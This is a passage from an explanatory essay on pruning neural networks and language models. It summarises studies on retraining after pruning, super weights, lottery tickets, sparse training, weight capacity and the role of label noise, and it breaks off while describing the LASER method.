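*Hidden in Plain Sight* reached a perplexity of 13.48 with the same LLaMA-2-7B model at 95% sparsity by removing the weights gradually while training on 524 million tokens. That is still far worse than an unpruned model, but a model with this perplexity can write sentences. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) shows that the benefit of training grows with sparsity in OPT-125M, a small model with an unpruned perplexity of 27.6. At 50% sparsity, SparseGPT gave a perplexity of 37.0, and a method that trains during pruning gave 30.8. At 90% sparsity, the perplexities were 6,987 and 79.8.

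Pruning without retraining measures how much the existing network depends on the deleted weights, while pruning with retraining measures how small a network can be and still learn the task from a good starting point. Even a weight that was essential in the original network can be deleted without a lasting loss of accuracy if retraining adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. Good accuracy after retraining therefore does not show that the deleted weights had no effect in the original network.

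A little retraining can repair extreme damage to a network. In *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-2 models on six languages and picked out the 1% of weights that had changed least relative to their size. Disturbing these weights raised perplexity on Chinese text above 70,000, while disturbing a random 1% left it below 7. Training a damaged model on 2,000 samples of Chinese text brought its Chinese perplexity back to 6.3 and also reduced its English perplexity from about 32,000 to 14. Most of the model's English must have survived the damage, even though the model could not produce it.

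With the damaged weights frozen, however, training on 50,000 samples brought Chinese perplexity down to 7.2, but English perplexity was still 1,276. Someone who tested the repaired model only on Chinese would have concluded that the damaged 1% was dispensable. Testing a pruned model on the same kind of data used to retrain it can therefore greatly overstate how much it has kept.

The pace of pruning matters as well as the amount of training. In *Gradually Compacting Large Language Models for Reasoning Like a Boiling Frog*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cut Llama3-8B to 5 billion weights by removing neurons and layers. Accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics) fell from 54.7% to 52.5% when they alternated small cuts with training on worked mathematics problems, and to 44.6% when they made the whole cut at once and then trained on the same data. The gap was wider when they used reinforcement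 learning to repair the model. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 85.7% to 84.9% with gradual cuts, but to zero with a single cut, because the model then produced only nonsense and there was nothing to reward.

Only the pruned models got the extra training in mathematics, so the comparison probably favours them. Llama's score on a harder set of mathematics problems rose from 16.0% to 18.5% after pruning removed three eighths of its weights, most likely because the extra training taught it something new.

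### Why neurons and layers are harder to remove

Deleting a neuron deletes all its weights, strong and weak. In the six-weight network, deleting neuron A or neuron B removes three weights, so there are two ways to reach 50% sparsity by deleting neurons. There are 20 ways to reach it by deleting individual weights, including those two. At the same sparsity, the best choice of individual weights is therefore at least as good as the best choice of neurons, and usually better. Engineers still remove whole neurons because this makes the weight matrices smaller, which speeds up computation on ordinary hardware. Scattered zeros usually save time only with special software or chips.

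Besides its attention heads, each layer of a typical language model has a feed-forward network, whose neurons process each position in the text separately. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that removed these neurons from four Qwen2.5 models specialised for mathematics or programming. The researchers ranked neurons by how much more active they were on the model's speciality than on general questions and small talk, and removed the lowest-ranked ones. They then tried to repair the models with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices. The table gives accuracy in per cent on GSM8K or on HumanEval (short programming problems), before and after this attempted repair.

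| Neurons removed | 7B maths | 1.5B maths | 7B code | 1.5B code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.5 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 62.8 |
| 5% | 93.3 / 93.1 | 82.5 / 82.6 | 81.7 / 82.9 | 47.6 / 48.8 |
| 15% | 89.2 / 90.3 | 76.5 / 78.7 | 74.4 / 82.9 | 38.4 / 51.2 |
| 20% | 85.7 / 88.3 | 68.9 / 74.4 | 65.9 / 78.1 | 32.9 / 44.5 |
| 35% | 57.9 / 73.8 | 22.4 / 51.3 | 43.3 / 68.3 | 6.7 / 31.1 |

Siam and colleagues conclude that accuracy declines much more steeply once more than 15 to 20% of feed-forward neurons are removed. This fits the two mathematics models, but the small programming model had already lost a quarter of its accuracy at 5%. Because the percentages count only feed-forward neurons, the share of all weights removed is smaller. Removing the 10% of neurons most specific to the task, instead of the least specific, destroyed performance completely.

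Many current models are mixtures of experts, in which each feed-forward layer consists of many separate networks ("experts") and each token passes through only a few of them. Experts are much easier to remove than neurons. In *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, Song and Zheng (2026) removed half the experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GLM-4.7-Flash and tested them, without retraining, on two sets of mathematics problems and two of programming problems. The Qwen model kept 93% of its original first-try accuracy, and the GLM model kept 76%. Both models kept all of their original coverage, which is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts (usually 2,048 for mathematics and 512 for programming).

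When Song and Zheng instead removed half the neurons from every expert, the models kept only 48% and 19% of their coverage, although they were almost exactly the same size as after removing whole experts. The Qwen model had 18.5 billion weights left in both cases. The difference is that removing whole experts barely changes how many weights process each token, because the model selects from a smaller pool, whereas removing neurons from every expert reduces the computation on every token. Removing half the layers, which also removes attention heads, left 9% and 5% of the coverage.

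Language models can still work with some layers removed because skip connections add each layer's output to a running set of values instead of replacing them. If a layer is missing, the next one still gets most of the input it expects. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) recounts that ShortGPT, which deletes the layers that change these values least, kept up to 85% of a model's accuracy after removing 20 to 30% of its layers. The damage looks worse when measured by perplexity. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), removing one layer in sixteen from Gemma-3-27B raised perplexity from 7.5 to 9.3. Removing one in eight multiplied it by 1.6, and by nearly 2 in the 4B version. Every method failed badly when more than a quarter of the layers were removed.

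Narrowing layers seems safer than deleting them when there is little retraining. Huang, Thede and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models*, compared the two methods in three models that answer questions about images. Deleting layers did more harm, especially on tests that require complex reasoning. Retraining on only 5% of the original training data could preserve over 95% of the original performance. They found that light pruning mainly disrupted the connection between the image and language parts, so retraining the small component that joins them was enough to repair it.

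### Super weights

At the opposite extreme are weights that a model cannot lose at all. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that deleting one particular weight from LLaMA-7B left it unable to write meaningful text. They compared this with deleting 7,000 of its other largest weights, some of them larger than the super weight:

| LLaMA-7B | Perplexity (Wikipedia) | Average accuracy on seven tests |
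|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 5.67 | 70.1% |
| 7,000 other large weights deleted | 6.08 | 69.2% |
| Super weight deleted | 1,211 | 35.1% |
| Super weight deleted, its activation restored | 721 | 50.1% |

A perplexity of 1,211 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 1,211 equally likely tokens.

The super weight sits in an early feed-forward layer, in the matrix that carries the neurons' values back to the model's running values. One neuron in that layer produces an unusually large value at a particular position in the text. The super weight multiplies this value and adds the result to one running value, which becomes enormous. Yu and colleagues call this enormous value a super activation. Skip connections carry it through all the later layers at the same size. Because it appears in the same place with the same size whatever the prompt, it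 works like a built-in constant, and the later layers learned their weights with it present.

Deleting the super weight shrinks this activation by 75%, and the later layers receive input unlike any in training. The model starts to assign more probability to common words and punctuation. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the unpruned model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most probable next word is "the", at 9.0%.

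To test this explanation, Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight but restored the super activation by hand, which recovered a little over 40% of the lost accuracy (last row of the table). The activation is therefore part of the mechanism, but more than half of the effect must come from elsewhere, perhaps from what the weight does at other positions in the text.

Super weights support the concentration claim only in a limited sense. They show that a model can depend critically on very few numbers, but those numbers do not store the model's knowledge. LLaMA-7B still has all its other weights after the deletion, but they no longer work because they depend on a signal that the deletion removed. A weight can therefore have very high removal importance while holding almost no information about the task.

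Most of the models Yu and colleagues examined had one to three super weights, and none had more than six. Super weights cannot be identified by size alone. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) found that deleting the largest weights did no harm in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B-it. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a similar phenomenon on a larger scale, in which a very small number of experts are crucial to the model.

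### What unchanged accuracy can hide

A pruned model that keeps its score on one test may have lost a great deal that the test does not measure. Long reasoning is the clearest case. Wang and colleagues removed layers from Qwen3-8B and tested it on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU and on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems that require thousands of tokens of working. Its MMLU score declined slowly, but its AIME24 score was close to zero once 10% of the layers had been removed.

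They say in their introduction that the collapse starts with the first deleted layer, but in their more detailed experiments Qwen3-8B performed fairly well without one layer and collapsed after losing two or three. A second model, s1.1-7B, was badly impaired after losing one. Fine-tuning the pruned models on up to 10,000 worked solutions helped but did not restore their original ability. They often got stuck in loops, repeating a deduction or expressions of doubt about a correct answer.

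Pruning harms long answers more than short ones because each token is another chance to make a fatal mistake. If pruning adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a mistake at every token, a one-token answer will still avoid one 99.9% of the time, but a 3,000-token answer will do so only 5% of the time. The effect may be weaker in real models, which can correct mistakes, but Song and Zheng's results are consistent with it. They tested programming problems that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had solved on every attempt before pruning. On the half that had needed longer answers, removing 30% of the feed-forward neurons cut the success rate from 100% to 30%.

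Accuracy can also hide damage because of how a test counts answers. In Siam and colleagues' experiments, the 7B mathematics model still scored 68.7% after losing 30% of its feed-forward neurons, but 99.7% of its outputs became repetitive or never ended. The model often gave the right answer before failing to stop, and the test counted that as correct.

Coverage doesn't measure how many attempts a model needs to solve a problem. When Song and Zheng removed 80% of Qwen3.6's experts, it still solved 27 of 30 AIME problems at least once, compared with 29 before. But to reach 90% of the original coverage, it needed 1,319 attempts per problem instead of 20, and about 60 times as many tokens. Some of those successes may have been luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have an 87% chance of producing the right one at least once in 2,048 attempts. Luck is a much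 less plausible explanation for the model that lost 50% of its experts, because it needed only 22 attempts to reach the same target.

Average accuracy is also a poor measure of performance on rare inputs, as the chest X-ray results of Khalid and colleagues showed. In *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason why a classifier can change internally while its average accuracy stays the same. They break down the classifier's confidence in an answer into contributions from combinations of image patches. As they pruned two image classifiers, the contributions of complex combinations (four or more patches) disappeared first, and accuracy fell noticeably only when simple combinations (up to three patches) began to disappear. Li and colleagues regard most of the complex combinations as noise, because about half push towards the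 right answer and half push away from it, so they largely cancel out. Losing them therefore does not affect average accuracy, but the classification of a few unusual images could still depend on them.

*Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) examines a case where pruning made a working mechanism interfere with its own task. GPT-2, a model with 117 million weights, can complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced this ability to 26 attention heads that perform the task together as a circuit. Some of these heads detect which name occurs twice and suppress it. Others, called "name movers", copy the remaining name to the output.

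The unpruned model preferred the right name in 94.8% of the test sentences. Faumi and Sumanathilaka then deleted the 30% of feed-forward neurons with the smallest incoming weights, leaving all 26 heads in place. Accuracy fell to 17.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two names. The name-mover heads still copied names, but now the wrong ones. One of the main name movers gave 65% of its attention to the repeated name and 5% to the correct one. Heavier pruning raised accuracy towards 50%, because it also weakened the misleading signal.

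Perplexity was a poor guide to which model had the worse fault. The model with the reversed circuit had a perplexity of 75. A model that had lost 30% of its attention heads at random had a higher perplexity, 140, but did better on the names, scoring 36.4%. Perplexity did show that something was wrong with both models, since the unpruned model's was only 11.5.

The cause of the reversal is also uncertain. Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute it to the loss of the largest neurons, which they think track who is who, but their method deletes the neurons with the smallest weights. Their measurements suggest that the heads received faulty information, but do not show which of the deleted neurons had supplied the correct information.

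Borobia and colleagues looked for hidden changes with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that translate a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained one autoencoder on the original model and another on the pruned one, and counted a feature as surviving if it had a close match in the pruned model's list. Rarely active features survived much more often than common ones. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3 1B's weights, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, but only 15% of the most common fifth.

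This is only weak evidence that pruning spares specialised knowledge. Two autoencoders trained on the same unpruned model from different random starting points shared only 1 to 4% of their features, and the comparisons between original and pruned models rely on a single starting point. If both autoencoders in a comparison began with the same random numbers, rare features could match only because training seldom adjusts them, so they stay close to where they started. The result also does not contradict the X-ray findings, because a rarely active feature is not the same as a rare kind of input.

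Borobia and colleagues also tested whether the features that survived pruning were the ones that mattered. They switched off features one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the unpruned Gemma 3 1B, the average change was nearly the same for the features that survived pruning best (0.695) and worst (0.696).

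## If most weights can be removed, why train so many?

A network that needs few weights after training may still need many during it, because nobody knows in advance which few will work. Pruning starts from a dense network that has already learned its task. When engineers instead train the small network from random weights, it usually learns more slowly and ends up less accurate. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) asked whether the small network itself or its starting values caused the problem.

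### Lottery tickets

Their procedure has four steps:

1. Give a dense network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the smallest of the trained weights.
4. Reset each surviving weight to its saved starting value.

"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" then trains the small network with the deleted weights held at zero. It calls the network a winning ticket if it matches the dense network's accuracy in no more training steps. The procedure finds smaller winning tickets when it deletes the weights over several rounds rather than all at once. Removing 20% of the remaining weights in each round leaves about 21% after seven rounds.

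Frankle and Carbin first tried this on a network with 266,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits. With 21% of its weights, it reached its lowest validation loss (the loss on examples kept out of training) in 38% fewer steps than the dense network. With 13.5%, its accuracy was more than 0.3 percentage points higher than the dense network's, and it didn't fall back to the dense network's level until only 3.6% of the weights were left. Tickets from networks that classify small colour photographs learned up to 3.5 times faster than the dense networks and were up to 3.5 percentage points more accurate.

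Both the choice of weights and their starting values mattered. When Frankle and Carbin kept a ticket's mask but drew new random starting values, the digit network began to lose accuracy with 21% of its weights left, instead of 2.9%.

Frankle and Carbin suggest that training a dense network mostly finds and trains a subset of weights that happened to start with good values. More weights would then help because they contain more possible subsets. Ten weights contain 45 different pairs, for example, and twenty contain 190. Frankle and Carbin call this explanation an untested conjecture. Their experiments show that small trainable networks exist inside dense ones, but finding each one required training the dense network first.

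### Larger networks need a later starting point

The procedure failed on larger image classifiers. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) tested it on ResNet-20, a 20-layer classifier that reached 91.7% accuracy with all its weights. When only 17% of the weights were kept and reset to their starting values, it reached 88.5%, about the same as when the kept weights were chosen at random.

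The remedy was to "rewind" the remaining weights to their values from shortly after the start of training. *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the same work, describes a ResNet-50 that kept its accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, after 80% of its weights were removed. The researchers rewound the remaining weights to their values from the sixth of 90 epochs, or passes through the training data.

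To find out why the delay helps, the researchers copied a network partway through training and trained the two copies on the same data in different random orders. They then measured the error of networks whose weights lie on a straight line between the two results, such as their average. If the error does not rise along the line, the random order no longer affects which region of solutions the network ends up in. ResNet-20 reached this point after 3% of its training and ResNet-50 after 20%. Pruned networks matched the dense network's accuracy only if they too had reached this point.

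This weakens the original idea that a ticket succeeds because of its lucky starting values. Larger networks seem to need a period of dense training before any small subset can train well alone.

### Tickets in pretrained language models

Pretrained models have already had that dense training. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a 110-million-weight BERT model on a task, deleted the smallest weights, reset the rest to their pretrained values and fine-tuned again. The table shows scores on four tasks at the highest sparsity where this worked. The last column shows scores when the weights to delete were chosen at random and the rest kept the same pretrained values.

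| Task | Sparsity | Dense model | Ticket | Random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 70% | 82.4 | 82.6 | 67.5 |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 90% | 90.2 | 90.0 | 76.3 |
| Finding answers in a passage (SQuAD) | 40% | 88.1 | 87.7 | 31.8 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WNLI) | 90% | 54.9 | 54.9 | 53.5 |

The WNLI result means little, because the dense model is barely better than guessing and a random mask does nearly as well. On the other three tasks, the choice of weights clearly matters, but the right choice depends on the task. A mask found on one task usually worked poorly on others. The exception was the mask found on BERT's pretraining task of filling in missing words, which worked on the other tasks at 70% sparsity.

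Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, pruned BERT by deleting its smallest weights and, separately, by deleting whole attention heads and layers. When they deleted whole components, even the worst subnetworks they could build remained highly trainable, so they concluded that most of BERT's pretrained weights are "potentially useful". A low importance score therefore did not mean that a component would train poorly.

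In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small language model needs to start as a larger one. They trained a model with the 8-billion-weight design of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens, removed about half its weights and retrained it on another 50 billion. They compared it with models of the same reduced design that started from random weights and were trained on either the last 50 billion tokens or all 250 billion. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on eight tests.

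| Pruning method | What it removes | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | Pruned | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron (depth) | Layers | 60.7 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| Minitron (width) | Parts of every layer | 59.9 | 66.3 | 67.5 |
| FLAP | Parts of every layer | 57.7 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 61.6 | 68.1 | 67.2 |

A network that starts from pruned weights easily beats one that starts from random weights when both are then trained on 50 billion tokens, although in tests of the two Minitron methods this advantage nearly vanished once they removed 81% of the weights. When total tokens are equal, including those used to train the large parent, the gap is small and sometimes reversed. Xu and colleagues conclude that only removing single weights keeps an advantage, but FLAP, which removes larger pieces, also beat its randomly initialised counterpart, so the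 method seems to matter as much as the size of the pieces removed. Even with equal total tokens, pruning took about 1.6 times as much computation because the parent had to be trained, using the usual estimate that computation is proportional to weights times tokens. Pruning is therefore a good shortcut for anyone who already has a large model, but training a small model for longer can give most of the same benefit.

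### Trying many weights, a few at a time

Dynamic sparse training trains only some of the network's weights at any time. It starts with a random sparse network. At regular intervals during training, it deletes the smallest active weights and activates the same number of inactive ones, so the number of active weights stays the same while their positions change.

Liu and colleagues argue that such a network gets the benefits of over-parameterisation spread out over time. They measure this with an exploration rate,

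R = (number of weights that have been active at any time) / (number of weights in the dense network).

Suppose a layer has 1,000 possible connections and uses 50 at a time. If training swaps 10 of them for untried ones on 20 occasions, it will have tried 50 + 200 = 250 connections, so R, the share of possible connections tried, is 25%.

Accuracy generally rose with the exploration rate. The 98% sparse network that matched its dense counterpart was a ResNet-34, trained with plenty of exploration on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Liu and colleagues also trained networks for up to 4,000 epochs instead of the usual 200 or so, which let the networks try more weights without swapping them faster. To check whether longer training alone explained the improvement, they stopped swapping weights after the usual time in some runs but kept training. These networks improved, but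 much less than those that kept swapping.

When connections were swapped every 10 or 30 steps, two of the networks tried every possible weight, yet did much worse than sparse networks whose connections never changed. A new weight needs time to grow, or it will be among the smallest at the next swap and be removed again. Liu and colleagues therefore say that only "reliably explored" weights count, meaning those that trained long enough to survive. But their formula counts every weight that was ever active, so the rate can reach 100% even when weights are removed too soon to be useful.

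The gains were also smaller on a harder task. On ImageNet, a dense ResNet-50 scored 76.8%:

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 80% sparsity | 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed connections | 72.1% | 67.7% |
| Changing connections | 75.8% | 73.8% |
| Changing connections, twice the training | 76.9% | 75.5% |

The networks whose connections changed during training matched the dense network only at 80% sparsity and with twice the training. They also chose new connections by their gradients, which required occasionally computing gradients for the inactive weights.

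Two studies from 2026 apply dynamic sparse training to language models. In *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues found that the loss jumped after every swap. Adam, the rule that usually sets the size of each training step, caused the jumps. It divides a weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, which a newly activated weight doesn't have. With the usual settings, a new weight's first step is about 3.2 times the learning rate (the basic step size), whereas an established weight typically moves by less than the learning rate. Starting new weights with smaller steps prevented the jumps. Xiao and colleagues report that, at high sparsity, larger models trained this way did only slightly worse than dense ones.

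Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, held the number of active weights fixed and varied the size of the pool they came from. At 50% sparsity, a model with 120 million active weights has a pool of 240 million. Across 500 training runs, enlarging the pool lowered the loss at first, but the benefit then levelled off or reversed. Wu and colleagues attribute this to having too little data to make use of so many candidates. For a fixed amount of data, the best sparsity was about 50%.

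A larger pool also made repeated data more useful. In their fitted formula, the effective amount of data after one pass and R further repetitions is

D′ = U + U·R\*(1 − e^(−R/R\*)),

where U is the amount of unique data and R\* measures how slowly repetition loses its value. R\* was 4.4 for dense models and about 6.9 at 50% sparsity. Sixteen passes over a text are then worth about 5 passes' worth of new text to a dense model and about 7 to the sparse one.

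### Why a better sparse network does not imply harmful weights

Liu and colleagues never deleted weights from a trained dense network, so their results do not support Tian and Lyu, who cite them as evidence that deleting weights does harm. Their experiments show that trying many weights during training helps, even if only a few are kept.

Liu and colleagues' sparse networks may have beaten dense ones because they overfitted less. The gap between accuracy on training examples and on new ones was smaller in sparser networks. They also cite earlier work in which sparse networks with similar losses used very different connections. If many different subsets work equally well, a weight that one network leaves out is not necessarily bad.

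Yang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning Before Training May Improve Generalization, Provably*, show how deleting weights before training can help even when the weights are chosen at random. They analyse a two-layer network whose inputs contain a signal in one position and random noise spread over many positions. A neuron that keeps its weight for the signal can still detect the signal, and it receives less noise because it has lost some of its other weights. As long as enough neurons keep their weight for the signal, the proven upper limit on the network's test loss falls as more weights are deleted.

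If too many weights are removed, the network memorises the noise in its training examples and does no better than guessing on new ones. The benefit of mild pruning comes from having fewer weights, because the weights are removed at random. However, a lower upper bound on the loss does not prove that the loss itself is lower, and real data are rarely so simple.

### How much can a weight store?

Another reason to train many weights is that a model needs capacity to store what it learns. Researchers can measure this capacity by training models on invented facts, because they know exactly how much information those facts contain. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which a program writes biographies of imaginary people. Each person's details, excluding the name, contain about 47.6 bits of information. Dividing the number of bits a model has learned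 by its number of weights gives its capacity in bits per weight.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that Allen-Zhu and Li used invented facts to estimate that language models store about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 1 billion weights could hold the details of about 42 million people. The paper also cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about 1 trillion weights and 100 passes through the data.

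Morris and colleagues estimated a higher capacity, 3.6 bits per weight, but they used random strings, a different kind of material. They also found that models memorise their training data until they are full, then memorise less of it as they begin to learn general patterns. Weights added after pretraining seem to have a similar capacity. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2.00 bits per weight in small matrices added to Qwen2.5-1.5B. This is a lower limit, because training was short and the measure excluded partly learned sequences.

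All these figures are averages over many weights, so they don't show which weights hold which facts.

### Does longer training use up the spare capacity?

If each weight can store only a few bits, training a network on more text should leave it with less unused capacity. Researchers have mostly tested this with quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a few values (16 for 4-bit weights). Quantisation tests the effect of small changes to the weights more than the effect of removing them, so the results may not carry over to pruning.

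Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small models and found that quantisation did more damage to those trained on more text. They describe the added loss as

δ = C · (D^a / N^b) · e^(−P/c),

where D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of weights, P is the number of bits per weight after rounding, and the other letters are fitted constants. Since a and b are similar, the damage depends mainly on the number of tokens per weight. Beyond some point, further training makes the quantised model worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into the weights, so that rounding destroys more of it. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reached a similar conclusion from larger published models.

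Later evidence points to a different cause. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, measured the damage from quantisation at many points in the training of published models. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, the damage rose early and then stayed roughly level while the model trained on about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. It shot up only when the developers began to reduce the learning rate, as they normally do near the end of training.

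Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then trained their own 160-million-weight model and reduced the learning rate after different amounts of text, from about 10 billion to 100 billion tokens. The damage was similar each time. When they used the learning-rate schedule from Kumar and colleagues' study, the damage again grew with the amount of text. With a schedule that stayed constant until near the end, the damage grew more slowly in a 70-million-weight model and didn't grow in the 160-million-weight one. Most of the apparent effect of training length therefore came from the schedule, although the remaining growth in the smaller model suggests that some of the effect was real.

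The curvature of the loss also rose sharply as the learning rate fell. Higher curvature means that a small change to the weights raises the loss more. A model can thus become more sensitive near the end of training even if it still has spare capacity. Developers can partly prevent this, since higher learning rates and averaging the weights from several points in training both reduced the damage.

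Model size does not reliably indicate spare capacity either. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on the same text. The larger models had seen fewer tokens per weight, so one might expect them to have more room to compensate for damage. The models had to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John with the right name.

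In each model, Gupta and colleagues disabled enough of the attention heads that copy the right name to remove 0.5 logits of direct support for that name (logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities). The rest of the network made up for the entire loss in the smallest model, but left 0.38 logits missing in the largest. They saw the same trend in OPT, another family of models.

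Much of the small model's resilience came from heads that normally lower the right name's score, rather than from spare copies of the disabled heads. They lower it by about 1.1 logits in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest. These heads respond to the copying heads' output, so when the copying heads fail, they lower the score less and the small model recovers more. This result concerns one task and damage of equal size. Kumar and colleagues found that, for the same amount of training text, quantisation raised the overall loss less in larger models, so a large model may suffer less damage even if it repairs less of it.

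## Do some weights make a trained network perform worse?

Pruned image classifiers often make slightly fewer errors on new images than the dense networks they came from, which suggests that some of the deleted weights were making the networks worse. The usual explanation, which Hassibi and Stork gave in the early 1990s, is that a network with too many weights overfits, or learns accidental details of its training examples that don't hold for new ones. Deleting weights reduces the network's capacity to learn those details.

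### A control with no weights removed

Pruning removes weights, but it also extends training. After each round of deletions, engineers raise the learning rate back to its early value and train the network again. If they delete 20% of the remaining weights per round, reaching 1% of the original number takes about 20 rounds, so the pruned network gets roughly 20 times as much training as the dense network it is compared with.

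Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, separated the effect of deleting weights from that of the extra training that accompanies it. They trained VGG-16, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), following the pruning procedure but deleting no weights. This unpruned network did as well as any pruned version with more than 1% of its weights left. With ordinary training, the unpruned network misclassified 6.6% of test images. The best pruned version misclassified 5.9% and the best unpruned version with extra training 6.0%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

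Extra training also matched or beat pruning on three larger combinations of network and dataset. The exception was a small network for reading digits, which had an error of 1.5% after one form of pruning and 1.8% after extra training.

At the sparsity that gave the best test results, Jin and colleagues found that the pruned networks generally fitted their training examples better than the normally trained dense ones did. This also contradicts the overfitting explanation, because a network that overfits less should fit its training examples less closely.

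### Wrong labels

Deleting weights helps when many training labels are wrong. Jin and colleagues relabelled 15, 30 or 60% of the training images with a different class chosen at random. Even at 60%, the right label is the most common one for each kind of image, because the wrong labels are spread over nine other classes. A network can therefore learn the right pattern if it does not memorise the errors.

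Jin and colleagues report that pruning lowered VGG-16's test error by 5.2, 16.1 and 34.6 percentage points at the three noise levels, though their detailed figures imply about 37 points in the last case. The table gives the test error in per cent for each training method.

| VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 | No added noise | 15% wrong | 30% wrong | 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, ordinary training | 6.6 | 17.5 | 31.5 | 62.7 |
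| Dense, extra training | 6.0 | 16.0 | 28.2 | 59.5 |
| Smallest weights deleted | 5.9 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 25.3 |
| Random weights deleted | 6.4 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 27.3 |
| Narrower layers from the start | 6.7 | 14.3 | 17.4 | 26.8 |
| Dense, suspect examples dropped | – | 8.8 | 10.1 | 17.8 |

The dense network had memorised the wrong labels. With 15% noise, its average loss on the mislabelled images was 0.06, which corresponds to giving the wrong label a probability of about 94%. After pruning, the loss on those images was 3.28, or a probability of about 4%. The loss on correctly labelled images rose much less, from 0.03 to 0.31.

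Pruning helped because it left the network fewer weights for memorising the errors, not because it found the weights that stored them. Deleting weights at random worked nearly as well as deleting the smallest ones on VGG-16, and it worked better at every noise level on two other classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32. Building a narrower network also gave most of the benefit.

A dense network does even better if the training examples that the pruned network gets wrong, which are mostly mislabelled, are removed instead of weights. Jin and colleagues dropped these examples and trained a dense network on the rest. With 60% noise, its error was 17.8%, compared with 25.3% for the pruned network (last row of the table).

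Ordinary datasets also contain some mislabelled images. For example, an ImageNet picture labelled "tusker" shows a wild boar. But the effect of such examples seems small. Jin and colleagues trained dense networks on part of CIFAR-10, and the error was at most 0.54 percentage points higher when that part included the examples that pruned networks fitted worst than when it included random examples instead.

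Pruning also helps little when a network hasn't memorised the wrong labels. ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet with 15% wrong labels, had an average loss of 7.5 on the mislabelled images, so it gave the wrong labels almost no probability. Its error was 26.2% after pruning and 26.0% after extra training without pruning. Large language models are probably more like this ResNet-50 than like VGG-16, since most have too few weights to memorise their training text.

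### Improving a model without retraining it

In these experiments, the networks were retrained after each deletion, so the remaining weights had changed before the test. A model that improves as soon as part of it is removed would be better evidence that the removed part was harmful. *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) reported such improvements from a method called layer-selective rank reduction (LASER).

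LASER relies on singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, or components. Each component is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, scaled by a number called its singular value. Components with larger singular values account for more of the matrix. The four incoming weights of the six-weight network from the first section split into two components, with singular values of 1.5 and 1:

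| Weight | Original value | Larger component | Smaller component |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input to A | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Second input to A | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| First input to B | 1 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Second input to B | −1 | −0.6 | −0.4 |

Discarding the smaller component gives the values in the third column, where all four weights have changed and none is zero. The output falls only from 8 to 7.2 for the input (2, 1), but from 4 to 0 for (1, 2). LASER therefore removes a pattern spread over the whole matrix, so we cannot conclude from its results that any particular weight was harmful.

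The full method has four steps:

1. Choose one weight matrix in one layer of a trained model.
2. Decompose it and keep only a chosen share of its components, starting with the largest.
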